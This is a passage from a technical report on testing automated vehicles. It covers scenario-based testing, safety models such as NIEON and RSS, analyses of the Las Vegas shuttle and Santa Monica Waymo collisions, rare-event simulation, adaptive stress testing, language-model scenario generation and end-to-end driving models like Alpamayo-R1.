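| Speed of the tractor's front | 0.1–1.5 m/s | 0.3 m/s | 1 m/s |
| Pause for a pedestrian | 0–20 s | 0 s | 8 s |
| Time for which the truck driver looks away | 0–20 s | 11 s | 15 s |
| Street width | 6–14 m | 10 m | 7 m |
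| Distance at which the shuttle detects the truck | 10–60 m | 45 m | 25 m |
| Shuttle's speed at that moment | 1–7 m/s | 4 m/s | 6 m/s |
| Free road behind the shuttle | 0–20 m | 6 m | 0 m |
| Rainfall | 0–20 mm/h | 0 mm/h | 10 mm/h |

In the harder case, the truck pauses, which could lead the software to treat it as parked, and then moves again at 1 m/s. A shuttle that has stopped 3 m away has three seconds before the truck reaches it, and it can't reverse because something is behind it. It should have stopped further back. The parameters don't include where the shuttle stops, because the software under test has to choose that.

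*Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020) defines a test case as a scenario with criteria for passing and failing. The criteria need as much thought as the numbers. For example, the program that failed on South 6th Street would pass a test that ended as soon as the shuttle had stopped without touching anything.

Realistic ranges require data. Reichenbächer and colleagues, two of whom work at Mercedes-Benz, are developing a way to collect this data from customers' cars. They describe each stretch of a recorded manoeuvre with an equation, such as a polynomial with six coefficients, so that a car could send a few numbers instead of a full recording. They hope to learn from many such records how often each combination of values occurs.

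The combinations matter because the standard requires developers to account for dependence between a scenario and its triggering condition. Suppose a car encounters a line of stopped vehicles on 1% of streets and hurrying children on 1%. If the two were independent, it would encounter both on one street in 10,000, but outside a school in the morning it encounters both every day.

### How many tests this takes

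If an engineer picks five values for each of the ten parameters in the table, testing every combination takes 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 runs. At 30 seconds each, that is more than nine years of simulated driving for a single functional scenario. An eleventh parameter would multiply the total by five (all figures here are calculated). Kusano and colleagues call this "parameter explosion" and note that it is worse in cities than on motorways.

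Combinatorial coverage reduces the number of tests by requiring only that every pair of values from different parameters appear together in at least one test. Ten parameters with five values each form 45 pairs of parameters, and each pair has 25 combinations of values, which makes 1,125 combinations to cover. Each test covers 45 of them, so covering them all takes at least 25 tests, and in practice a few dozen are enough. Covering every combination of values for any three parameters takes at least 125 tests, and for any six it takes at least 15,625.

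Covering pairs of conditions takes far fewer tests than covering every combination, and this approach is justified if most failures depend on only two or three conditions. But it can miss failures that depend on more. Suppose the shuttle collides only when four parameters each take one particular value: the angle, the tractor's speed, the driver's inattention and the space behind. A given test has a 1 in 625 chance of including all four values, so 40 tests designed to cover pairs have only about a 6% chance of finding the failure.

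Engineers can also choose their five values well. Menzel and colleagues mention dividing a range into classes within which the system should behave alike, then testing at the boundaries between them. They add that these techniques do not establish how much coverage is enough. Waymo prioritized breadth over exhaustive sampling in its collision tests, and Kusano and colleagues leave the search for unknown problems to other methods, including large-scale simulation.

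### The competent and careful driver

No vehicle can avoid every collision, so a test needs a criterion for which ones the vehicle should have avoided. As Kusano and colleagues quote it, ISO 34502, a 2022 standard for scenario-based safety evaluation, offers two ways to set that criterion. A developer can either set an upper limit on how often hazardous behaviour may occur, or model a competent and careful human driver and require the system to prevent any accident that driver would have prevented.

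Waymo's model is called NIEON, for "non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict". It represents a sober driver who never looks away, and Kusano and colleagues acknowledge that no such person exists. Waymo's *Benchmarking AV safety* (2022) explains that traditional estimates tend to overstate response times in situations that develop fast and understate them in situations that develop slowly. NIEON's response time therefore grows with the time that the surprising event takes to unfold. When braking, the model increases its deceleration steadily up to a maximum. Unlike any real driver, it also tries braking, swerving left and swerving right, and takes whichever turns out best.

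Waymo compares its software with this model driver in groups of similar scenarios, counting both collisions and events likely to cause serious injury. The software must do at least as well as the model in every group, so that good results with cars turning left cannot offset bad ones with cyclists. The company sets a faster response time for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than for those with vehicles. It concentrates on scenarios of medium difficulty, because those that every driver passes, or that no driver could pass, do not help distinguish better drivers from worse ones.

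NIEON is a demanding benchmark for responding to another road user's surprising action. In reconstructions of fatal crashes, it prevented 84% of the serious injury risk when it replaced the road user who had to respond. But the tests cover only this responding role, and they begin when a conflict does. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), a survey of driver models, associates "careful" with perceiving a risk in time. A driver who slows down before any conflict begins is careful in this sense, and NIEON does not represent this behavior.

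### The collision in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, at about 8.30 a.m., a Waymo robotaxi without passengers hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) states that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, and that a fully attentive human would have hit her at about 14 mph. The 14 mph figure comes from a model that Waymo built and ran, and Waymo published the result without the inputs. The company describes the model as peer-reviewed, but peer review of a model does not cover its application to a particular crash.

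If the figures are right, the lower speed is a worthwhile improvement, because a car at 14 mph has more than five times the kinetic energy of the same car at 6 mph. The improvement came from a very small difference in timing. Assuming both drivers braked at 7 m/s², the robotaxi began braking about 0.3 seconds earlier than the modelled human (calculated).

The NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), gives no impact speed but describes the scene. The robotaxi had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school. It turned left and drove past five vehicles queuing at a stop sign in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the fifth vehicle and ran across the road in front of the robotaxi. The car was traveling at 17 mph, well below the 25 mph limit, but a 15 mph zone had ended only about 40 feet (12 m) before the place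 where it hit her.

Koopman, in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, objects that the comparison measures only the reaction after the child became visible. He argues that a careful driver would already have slowed for a school drop-off, where a child appearing between cars is an ordinary event. In Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), he similarly observed that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records. In *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the US regulator NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the time, the place and the children nearby.

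A short calculation supports Koopman. At a constant rate of braking, stopping distance is proportional to the square of the speed. Slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes a distance proportional to 17² − 6² = 253, while stopping from 15 mph takes one proportional to 15² = 225. So if Waymo's figures are correct, a robotaxi that began braking at the same point from 15 mph would have stopped before it reached her. The human driver in Waymo's model, who reacts more slowly, would also have avoided her at about 13 mph, if the robotaxi took between 0.2 and 0.5 seconds to react. Driving a few miles per hour slower would therefore have helped more than the computer's faster reaction did. The NTSB was still investigating in September 2026, and its findings could change this analysis, but reaction speed alone is too narrow a standard for judging whether a driver is careful.

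### Rules for keeping a safe distance

Some engineers would rather write rules that hold in every scenario than test many scenarios one by one. The best-known proposal is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), from Mobileye, which develops driver assistance and self-driving technology. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) point out that nobody can guarantee to avoid every crash, since a car boxed in on a motorway can do nothing if the drivers around it decide to hit it. They aim instead for a vehicle that never causes a crash and that allows for reasonable mistakes by others.

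RSS expresses five common-sense rules mathematically. A driver should not hit anyone from behind, should not cut in recklessly, should treat right of way as something others give, should be careful where visibility is limited, and should avoid an accident whenever it can be done without causing another. The fourth rule is relevant to Santa Monica because it concerns people the car cannot see yet.

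For the first rule, the safe distance behind another vehicle going the same way is

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/2b − w²/2B

or zero if the result is negative. Here v is the speed of the rear car and w that of the front car. The rear car takes a response time ρ, during which it may, at worst, still be accelerating at a. After that it brakes at b or harder. The front car brakes at B at most. The first three terms add up to the distance that the rear car needs to stop, and the last is the distance that the front car covers while stopping.

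As an illustration, suppose two cars are travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s). The rear car accelerates at 2 m/s² during a response time of 0.5 s, then brakes at 4 m/s², while the front car brakes at 8 m/s². The rear car needs 6.9 + 0.3 + 27.7 = 34.9 m to stop and the front car needs 12.1 m, so the safe distance is about 23 m. With a response time of 1.5 s, it would be about 47 m.

If the gap falls below the formula's minimum, the rear car must brake at a rate of at least b after its response time, and the formula ensures that it has enough room to do so. A car that always does this never hits the one in front, because every dangerous moment ends either with a safe gap or with the car at a standstill. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports that engineers used theorem-proving software to check a proof for motion along the road.

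The proof holds only if its assumptions do, so there may be a crash if the front car brakes harder than B. Engineers could guard against this by choosing an extremely high B, but the car would then have to assume that anything ahead could stop instantly and, in this example, stay 35 m back. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider that unworkable in traffic and want regulators to help choose the values.

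IEEE 2846, a standard from the engineering association IEEE, lists the assumptions about other road users that a safety model must include as reasonably foreseeable, such as how hard a vehicle ahead might brake or how long another driver might take to respond. It does not set values for these assumptions, so developers and regulators still have to decide, for example, how inattentive a driver to plan for.

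### The rules applied to Las Vegas

RSS has a second formula for vehicles moving towards each other, which adds the stopping distances of both. RSS also covers articulated trucks, by considering the worst-placed point on each vehicle. A swinging tractor moves partly sideways, so treating it as an oncoming vehicle is a simplification, but a useful one. With the values from the motorist's example above, the calculated gap needed between a stationary shuttle and a tractor approaching at 0.3 m/s is only about 1 m, so Navya's 3 m was ample. If the truck driver takes 2 s to respond instead of 0.5 s, and might be speeding up meanwhile, the calculated gap is about 7 m, and the shuttle stopped much too close. Whether the shuttle kept a safe distance under the formula therefore depends on the values somebody chooses to assume for the truck driver.

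The basic rules place the responsibility on the truck either way. A vehicle at a standstill in a dangerous situation has a duty not to drive forward, and the shuttle met that duty. Waymo's tests would not have counted the collision against the shuttle either, because the collision count that Kusano and colleagues describe excludes collisions in which the automated vehicle is stationary. It excludes them partly because including them would require predicting what other drivers do next.

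Under the fifth rule, if another driver fails to respond properly, the vehicle must also avoid the collision if it can do so without endangering anyone else. To predict whether a manoeuvre would work, RSS assumes that the other vehicle continues its present motion. Reversing would have qualified. The rules allow a vehicle to back away once it has stopped, the shuttle had about 6 m of empty street behind it, and even with the 1 m threshold, nearly three seconds would have remained after the truck driver should have responded. At a gentle 1 m/s², the shuttle could have backed up about 3 m in 2.5 seconds (calculated).

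So the shuttle was blameless under the basic rules but, at least on a plain reading, it broke the fifth, since the definition of a permitted manoeuvre makes no exception for software that cannot select reverse. The fifth rule also has a gap. It defines an evasive manoeuvre only as movement, so it does not count sounding a loud horn, which might have solved the problem.

### The authors' blind spots

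A list of situations, like the parameters in a logical scenario, contains only what developers thought of or looked up. If a developer had pictured the truck as a rigid box, the table above would have had no row for the angle between tractor and trailer, and the tractor would not have swung into the shuttle's lane in any of the millions of tests. Menzel and colleagues say in a footnote that a complete set of requirements is impossible for higher levels of automation. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warn that developers may tune a system to the listed scenarios, and they call the argument that it will then cope with similar ones "weak at best". Their own rules have a related problem because they depend on assumptions that someone has to foresee.

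Defenders of the method can reply that it does not depend on a complete list. ISO 21448 has a separate category for situations nobody has thought of and requires evidence about them, for example from tests that vary parameters at random. It also requires a process for monitoring vehicles after release, so that new triggering conditions lead to a new evaluation. Developers can also add entries from crash records, which contain many situations that engineers would not have thought of themselves.

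Language models may widen the range further. In *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026) use one model to write scenarios from a description of a system and its surroundings, a second to criticise them, and a simulator to run the results. They report finding more edge cases and hazards than with baseline techniques, in scenarios built from obstacles and waypoints. A language model is trained on far more accounts of odd events than any engineer has encountered, but most of those accounts were written by people, so the model probably misses some of the same situations that people miss.

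This reply answers the objection that lists are useless, but only partly answers the objection that they have blind spots. Kusano and colleagues state that Waymo's collection converges on a representative set of scenarios for a given operational design domain. Finding few new entries would be good evidence that the collection covers the kinds of conflict the process is designed to find. Those conflicts involve surprising actions by other road users, whereas at the intersection in May 2026 the Waymo car itself acted surprisingly.

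## The case for searching for unforeseen failures in simulation

Because lists of scenarios have these blind spots, many researchers prefer to have a computer search for failures. Engineers still decide what a simulated scene may contain and what counts as a failure, but they no longer have to guess which mix of speeds, positions and timings will produce one. The collisions described earlier partly support this approach, because they mostly arose from combinations of familiar elements, and a computer can try far more combinations than a person can.

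### How a search works

The search runs the driving software in a simulator, which calculates how vehicles and people move and, in more elaborate versions, what the car's sensors would detect. Engineers choose a parameter space, which defines what the search may vary and within what limits, as in the ten-row table for the Las Vegas truck. They also need a measure of danger, which scores each run, and an optimiser, a program that uses the scores of past runs to choose the values for the next one.

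A common measure of danger is time to collision, the gap between two road users divided by the speed at which it is closing. A car 20 m behind another vehicle and closing at 5 m/s has a time to collision of 4 seconds. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) uses the smallest value reached during a simulated run. Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road and the smallest value is 4 seconds. An optimiser makes the pedestrian start half a second later, and the value falls to 2.5 seconds. It keeps that change and tries another, until a run reaches zero, which is a collision. If runs were scored only as "crash" or "no crash", the optimiser could not detect which changes made a run more dangerous, since nearly every run would get the same score.

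The 2018 paper argues against trying to prove that driving software is always correct, because nobody can define "correct" well enough. For example, a car might run a red light to escape an out-of-control truck behind it, without harming anyone. The paper instead estimates the probability that the time to collision falls below a chosen threshold in ordinary traffic.

### Estimating a one-in-a-million failure

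The obvious way to estimate such a probability is Monte Carlo simulation, which draws runs at random, with the same frequencies as real traffic, and counts the failures. If failures have a small probability p, the typical error after N runs, as a fraction of p, is about 1/√(Np). *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles* (2019) notes that measuring the probability of a one-in-a-thousand event with an error of 1% takes 10 million runs. For a one-in-a-million event, the same precision would take 10 billion runs, and a million runs would have a 37% chance of containing no failure at all (both figures are this report's calculations).

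Importance sampling makes dangerous conditions more common in the simulation and then corrects for having done so. *A Versatile Approach to Evaluating and Testing Automated Vehicles* (2017) sets out the mathematics, which leads to the estimator

p̂ = (1/N) Σ I(xᵢ) · f(xᵢ)/f\*(xᵢ)

Here x is the full set of values in a run, and I(x) is 1 if the run ends in a failure and 0 if it doesn't. Those values have probability f(x) in real traffic and f\*(x) in the altered simulation, which produces the N runs. A failure that is 1,000 times as likely in the simulation as on the road therefore counts as a thousandth of a failure. The estimate is right on average as long as every failure that could happen on the road could also happen in the simulation.

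Suppose a shuttle collides only when three independent conditions coincide: a sharply angled truck, a truck driver looking away, and no room to reverse. Each occurs in 1 run in 100, so the probability of a collision is 0.01³, or one in a million. Now let the simulation produce each condition in half of all runs. One run in eight then ends in a collision, and each collision is given a weight of (0.01/0.5)³ = 0.000008 to correct for this. A thousand runs give about 125 collisions, so the estimate is 125 × 0.000008 / 1,000 = 0.000001, which matches the true probability. The typical error of such an estimate is about 8%. Plain random sampling would need about 140 million runs for the same accuracy.

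It is hard to know which conditions to make more common. As *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Using Piecewise Mixture Models* (2017) points out, the ideal choice of f\* would remove the error, but finding it requires the probability that the engineers are trying to estimate. A poor choice can also mislead them. Suppose the shuttle has a second, equally rare fault that depends on three other conditions, and the simulation leaves those conditions at 1 in 100. A thousand runs would almost certainly miss it, and the engineers would report a risk of one in a million, give or take 8%, when the true risk was two in a million.

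*TeraSim* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulator that learns which dangers to make more common. The simulator, developed mainly at the University of Michigan, starts from a model of normal traffic and adds dangers, each with a trigger, a behaviour and a probability based on crash statistics. For example, a driver who comes within 20 m of a vehicle moving at least 5 m/s slower may fail to brake. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error, then makes dangers more frequent when they are most likely to matter. Sun and colleagues claim that this makes estimating crash rates 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

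They tried the simulator on the planning software of Autoware, an open-source automated driving system. After about 6,000 runs, they estimated 4.16 × 10⁻³ crashes per mile, or one every 240 miles, about 2,000 times the rate they give for an average human driver. They did not compare this estimate with Autoware's record on real roads, and the software received perfect information about its surroundings, so the figure is weak evidence of how Autoware would drive in a city. Autoware was also an easy test of the method, because a system that crashes every 240 miles would soon crash in plain random simulation too.

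In one of the failures they found, another vehicle cut in front of the Autoware car, which braked hard and stopped completely. Once the way was clear, the car set off so slowly that the driver behind ran into it. The two drivers' mistakes arose separately in the simulated traffic, so no engineer had to think of combining them.

### Adaptive stress testing

Importance sampling estimates how often a system fails, while adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely way it could fail. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, 2018) applied the method to a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system, and *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) adapted it to cars.

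In one experiment, a simulated car approaches a crosswalk as one or two pedestrians cross. At each time step, an adversary program chooses how the pedestrians accelerate and what errors to add to the car's sensor readings. The program scores 0 for a collision. If the run ends without one, it loses 10,000 points plus 1,000 times the final distance between the car and the nearest pedestrian, which steers the search towards near misses. It also loses a little at every step, and more the further its choices are from typical behaviour. The highest score therefore goes to the collision that requires the least unusual behaviour.

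Koren and colleagues compared a tree search, which explores branching sequences of choices, with a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. Both found collisions, but the network's were more likely to occur and took fewer simulation steps to find. Collisions were easy to find because the driving model ignored anyone who had not yet stepped into the road, and the researchers acknowledge that the model was unsafe. The network also needed access to the simulator's internal state and a new search for each starting position. Koren and Kochenderfer (2019) tried to remove both limits in *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing*.

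Lee also describes a version that looks for runs in which one system fails and another does not. Engineers could use it to compare a new software release with the old one and find faults that the new release introduced, such as the fault behind Cruise's bus collision.

One objection is that an adversary that controls everyone else on the road can always cause a crash. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) confirm in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* that the method tends to produce unavoidable collisions, such as a pedestrian walking into a stopped car, and to find similar ones repeatedly. They tried two changes to the reward. One counts a collision only if the car broke the safe-distance rules of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety during the run, and the other favours collisions that differ from those already found. With the original reward, the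 car was not at fault in most of the collisions. With the first change, it had behaved improperly in all of them, usually for more than a quarter of the run.

That change would have removed the Las Vegas collision from the results. Corso and colleagues set the reaction time to zero. Calculated with that setting and their braking values, the gap between truck and shuttle would have counted as unsafe only in the last 10 cm, when the shuttle was already standing still, which the rules allow. The original version could have kept the collision, but engineers would have had to find it among many others in which somebody runs into a stationary vehicle. It might be better to also count breaches of the fifth rule, which requires avoiding accidents where possible, since the shuttle arguably broke it by failing to reverse.

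### Scenarios written by language models

The methods described so far vary what happens in a scene that people have set up, but language models can also propose the scene itself. *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL* (2026) uses them to turn crash records into simulations, which engineers otherwise have to do by hand. According to the paper, earlier attempts with language models produced syntax errors and self-contradictory scenes.

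Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) address both problems in *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*. In their system, developed at Huawei, a language model translates a description of a crash type into signal temporal logic, a formal notation for conditions that must hold at certain times. A checking program sends faulty drafts back for repair. Another program then alters one vehicle's path in a scene of normal traffic, as little as possible, until that vehicle threatens the car under test. After that, the program works out how the car could respond, and the car may not react before the threat is visible.

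This order prevents the program from making the car safe by moving the attacker out of its way. To be valid, a scenario had to contain a real threat that the car could avoid. In 400 attempts at cut-ins and sudden braking, the system produced a valid scenario 71% of the time, compared with 57% for the best alternative, a hand-tuned formula. The system's rate fell to 1% when the conditions for each vehicle could move both vehicles. Zeng and colleagues wrote the program that judged validity, although they kept its code separate from the method's, and no outside group has yet repeated the test.

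The rate was much lower when language models drafted specifications for a wider range of crash types: 152 of 698 attempts were valid, against 100 of 698 when the models wrote optimisation code instead. On the narrower comparison that the team had fixed in advance, the difference was 4 percentage points, with an interval from −8 to +14, so drafting specifications may have no real advantage. The scenarios still seem useful for testing, because two learned driving planners failed more often in them than in the unaltered scenes, by 5 to 15 percentage points. Braking at 2 m/s² or less would have avoided a collision in every valid cut-in and braking scenario from the 400 attempts, so those scenarios did not make a crash unavoidable.

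The language-model system from Hodge and colleagues adds a feedback loop. If the vehicle under test often fails in a scenario, the language model writes variations on it. If the vehicle performs well, the model has to write a scenario unlike its recent ones. Hodge and colleagues generated 512 scenarios this way and 512 with each of two random methods, then ran every scenario 50 times.

The language model's scenarios caused more failures than the random ones, but they usually contained the maximum number of obstacles and targets, and sometimes more obstacles than allowed, so part of the model's advantage may come from crowding the room. Random layouts with equally many objects would have made a fairer comparison. The vehicle was a simulated robot moving among static obstacles in a round room, which is very different from a car in traffic. The random layouts covered the room more evenly, and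 Hodge and colleagues recommend using both methods.

### Scenes that no fleet has recorded

A world model is a learned simulator that generates ways a traffic scene could unfold. Waymo (2026) announced one in *The Waymo World Model*. Waymo adapted it from Genie 3, a general-purpose Google DeepMind model trained on a very large collection of videos, and trained it further to produce lidar readings as well as camera images. Engineers can describe a scene in words, arrange the road and its users themselves, or change how the Waymo car drives through a recorded scene. They can also convert an ordinary dashcam video into what a Waymo car's sensors would have registered. Waymo's demonstrations include a tornado, an elephant, a flooded street with floating furniture, and a broken-down truck facing the wrong way.

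Training on general video is an advantage, because a simulator trained only on a fleet's own recordings has little basis for generating a tornado. But Waymo gives no error rates, no comparison with other simulators and no results from outside testers, and does not mention any fault that these scenes revealed. The simulated lidar readings are particularly hard to check for the strangest scenes, since few if any real readings exist to compare them with. Sun and colleagues, writing a year earlier about other world models, argue that road users behave less plausibly and break the laws of physics more often as a simulation gets longer. Waymo concedes that long scenes are harder to keep stable, but says a more efficient version of its model can produce them.

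Elephants are also unlikely to be the main danger. Judging by the five collisions examined earlier, simulating a thousand variations of a scene with a police officer at a busy intersection would probably be more useful than simulating one encounter with a lion. A world model might be able to generate those variations too, if prompted to.

Another objection to both language models and world models is that the scenes they generate have no known probability. Importance sampling needs f(x), the frequency of a situation in real traffic, and neither kind of model supplies it. The scenes are still useful, because engineers can repair a fault without knowing how often it would cause a crash. But they cannot turn the results into a crash rate, and they may have trouble deciding which faults to repair first. TeraSim avoids this problem by taking its probabilities from crash data, which works only for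 dangers common enough to appear in that data.

Adaptive stress testing has a milder form of the same problem, because its "most likely" collision depends on a model of how people behave. The pedestrians in Koren and colleagues' experiment hold their course on average, wherever the car is, and the researchers leave a more realistic model for later work.

### Measuring the gap between simulation and road

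Zeng and colleagues measure the gap between simulated and recorded motion using the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly the average amount by which one set of values would have to shift to match another. On nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings, the accelerations in two random halves of the real data differ by 0.15 m/s². The accelerations of simulated vehicles differ from the real data by 0.47 m/s² before the program turns them into attackers and by 0.89 m/s² afterwards. Some of the increase is intentional, since an attack is not typical driving, but the measure cannot distinguish a manoeuvre that people rarely make from one that nobody would make.

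Another check is to compare how often crashes occur in simulated and real traffic. Sun and colleagues adjust their simulator until the two rates match. This is worth doing, but a simulator could match the overall crash rate and still get the proportions of different kinds of crash wrong.

Running the same test in simulation and on a real track is more convincing. The University of Michigan has a test track, Mcity, and a detailed virtual copy of it, so researchers could stage a cut-in on each and compare how the software responds. Sun and colleagues show the track and its copy side by side but report no such comparison. To check simulated sensor data, engineers can recreate a recorded drive in the simulator and see whether the software detects the same objects as it did in the real data. All these comparisons depend on real driving data, so they cannot show that the simulator is accurate for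 situations that nobody has recorded or staged.

A simulation that leaves out perception would have missed Uber's fault in Tempe. This limit applies to the scenarios from Zeng and colleagues, which contain only the paths of road users, and to the test that produced Autoware's crash rate. Koren and colleagues come closer by adding errors to a pedestrian's position and speed, but their simulated car always identifies a detected pedestrian as a pedestrian.

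### Whether a search would have found the Las Vegas truck

The system from Zeng and colleagues could not have produced the Las Vegas collision, because it treats each vehicle as one rigid body and includes no attacking vehicles that reverse. Its nuScenes runs also last only 5 seconds, whereas the truck took 11 seconds to reach the stationary shuttle. Koren and colleagues simulate only pedestrians around the car, and Hodge and colleagues simulate only static obstacles. Waymo's world model could perhaps generate a reversing articulated truck, but an engineer would have to request one, and Waymo has published no evidence that the simulated tractor would swing as a real one does.

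The search could also have missed the danger by measuring it as time to collision, which was still about 10 seconds when the shuttle stopped. A run that ended there would have looked harmless.

But if Navya had simulated a truck with a pivot, let each run continue after the shuttle stopped, and counted any contact as a failure, the search would have been easy. At a rate of 1 collision per 625 random runs, as in the earlier example with four parameters, 3,000 runs would have a better than 99% chance of including at least one collision (calculated), even without importance sampling or an adversary.

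The hard part would have been deciding to give the truck a pivot. A developer might include one just because articulated trucks have them, without foreseeing the collision or considering where the tractor's nose goes when the trailer backs into an alley. The simulator would calculate the nose's path from the geometry, and the collision would appear in the results.

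## The case for training a driver that generalises

A simulated truck can swing its front into the shuttle's lane only if a developer has given it a pivot. Some developers would rather not rely on anyone anticipating such details. They expect a model trained on enough varied driving to learn that a large vehicle turning across a street needs room, and to keep clear of one even if its shape is unfamiliar. Tesla and the British company Wayve have built their driving software on this idea. The chipmaker NVIDIA also develops such models, and Waymo's researchers study them, although that research does not describe the software in Waymo's robotaxis.

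The idea is attractive because people manage without a list. Few driving instructors mention sofas, but most drivers will steer round one.

### One model in place of several

An end-to-end model is a learned driver that maps sensor data to a planned path, and engineers train it as a whole. In the simplest form of training, the model receives a few seconds of recorded camera images and predicts the path the human driver took next. A training program adjusts the model to bring its predicted path closer to the driver's actual path, and repeats this over a very large number of recordings.

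In a modular system, by contrast, engineers decide what each stage passes to the next. *A Survey of Reasoning in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Yu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists information loss between modules and overreliance on predefined rules among the weaknesses of this design. Uber's collision in Tempe, where the system discarded a pedestrian's path when the class label changed, involved both. An end-to-end model does not need to label an object correctly before responding to it. But it could still learn an equally bad habit from its training recordings, and nobody would find that habit by reading the code.

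More training data helps, though perhaps less than enthusiasts hope. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) reports that increasing the training data from 100,000 to 500,000 video segments reduced the error in predicted paths by 13%, from 1.016 to 0.880 m. Increasing it again to 2 million segments reduced the error only to 0.874 m. The experiment used a small model and a fixed number of training steps, so a larger model trained for longer might have gained more from the extra data. The test also covered driving of all kinds, where rare events carry very little weight, so the average error doesn't show how much the model improved on those events, if at all.

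### Finding rare events in a fleet's logs

Most recorded driving is uneventful, so companies search their logs for the exceptions. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Waymo did this for a public dataset. Waymo's software had already labelled the road users and the map in each recording. Waymo applied rules to those labels to find patterns, such as an oncoming vehicle cutting across the car's path, and used Google's Gemini model to search for particular unusual objects. The automated search kept 6,888 of 6,391,012 miles, or 0.1%. Human reviewers kept 30% of that, about 2,000 miles (calculated).

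For *nuReasoning*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) searched the logs of Motional, another developer of driverless cars. Gemini rated the difficulty of 30-second clips from 1 to 10, and experts checked those that scored at least 5, confirming 82% of them. A clip qualified only if the unusual event made the vehicle change its behaviour, for instance by braking or changing lane. This rule excludes unusual events that need no response, but it could also exclude cases where the vehicle should have responded but did not.

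Mining misses some of the same situations that listing does. Someone has to write the rule that finds a pickup on a tow hook, and the rule relies on labels from perception software that may have misread the scene. A language model widens the search, but people still tell it what to look for or how to judge difficulty.

The events it finds are also not especially rare. Waymo selected about one mile in every 3,000. Collisions like the one in which a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian are so much rarer, by Cruise's estimate, that Waymo's 6.4 million miles of logs probably contain none. Good results on such data are evidence about the more common part of the long tail.

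### Knowledge from outside driving

No fleet can record everything, so many developers now start with a model that has already learned from other sources. A vision-language-action model is first trained on large collections of images and text, and engineers then teach it to produce a path. Yu and colleagues use the example of a ball rolling into the street. A car with some general knowledge could slow down because a child may follow, even if its developer's fleet had never recorded such an event. Many of these models also write brief reasoning before they choose a path, since intermediate steps often help language models with difficult problems.

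General knowledge is much less useful for measurement. Huang and colleagues tested several models on questions about Motional's recordings. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 69% of the multiple-choice questions about a scene's geometry correctly, but when asked for coordinates, it gave a close enough answer only 2.4% of the time. Training on the dataset raised the coordinate score of a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B, from 0.1% to 46%. A model may therefore be able to infer what a ball in the street implies but not locate the ball accurately.

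### How Alpamayo-R1 chooses a path

NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1 combines these ingredients. In the published experiments, it received the previous 2 seconds of the car's motion and of images from two forward-facing cameras, one wide-angle and one telephoto. Engineers could also supply the route. An encoder turned each image into tokens, the small units that a language model processes.

The language model then writes a reasoning trace of about 40 tokens. At one set of roadworks, the trace included the sentence "Ego is nudging to the right to avoid construction barriers", where "ego" means the car itself. An earlier version of the model overlooked the barriers and described an ordinary drive.

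A separate decoder produces the path from the images, the car's motion and the reasoning. It uses a method called flow matching, which starts with random numbers and gradually changes them into a plausible sequence of controls. Each step is

a ← a + δ · v(a, o, r)

Here a is the draft sequence, o the observations and r the reasoning trace. The trained decoder supplies v, the direction in which to change the draft, and δ is the size of the step. After five or ten steps, the decoder has produced an acceleration and a curvature for each of 64 moments, a tenth of a second apart. A simple model of vehicle motion converts these into positions, which prevents sideways jumps that no car could follow.

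NVIDIA trained the model in three stages on 80,000 hours of driving from 25 countries. The model first learned to output paths, then learned from 700,000 video segments with written explanations. Most of the explanations were produced automatically, and humans verified about a tenth of the examples. Annotators had to identify the causes of each decision using only the 2 seconds of video before it, to avoid citing anything the driver could not yet have seen.

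The last stage was reinforcement learning, with rewards for the reasoning, for the path, and for agreement between them. Another AI model graded the reasoning against a reference explanation. The path reward favoured staying close to the human driver's path, avoiding collisions and moving smoothly. A set of rules checked whether the path matched the manoeuvre described in the reasoning.

Those rules cover only a fixed list of decisions, such as yielding, stopping, changing lane and pulling over. The published list does not include reversing or sounding a horn, and a trace that fits no decision on the list gets no reward for agreement. NVIDIA did include clips in which the car backs away from a hazard, so the model could learn the movement. But a trace with the right answer for South 6th Street might have received less reward than one whose answer was to wait.

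NVIDIA compared the model with a version trained on the same segments without the explanations. On difficult recordings, the error was 0.868 m with the explanations and 0.994 m without them. These figures use the best of six proposed paths, which understates the error because a car can drive only one. In 75 difficult simulated scenes, the share in which the car left the road fell from 17% (±3 percentage points) to 11% (±2). *Alpamayo-R1* also claims a 25% reduction in close encounters, but that is a fall from 4% to 3%, or about one scene, and the margins are larger than the difference. The improvement in staying on the road is much stronger evidence. A test car also drove through city traffic without human intervention, but NVIDIA does not give the distance.

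### Why distance from a human path misleads

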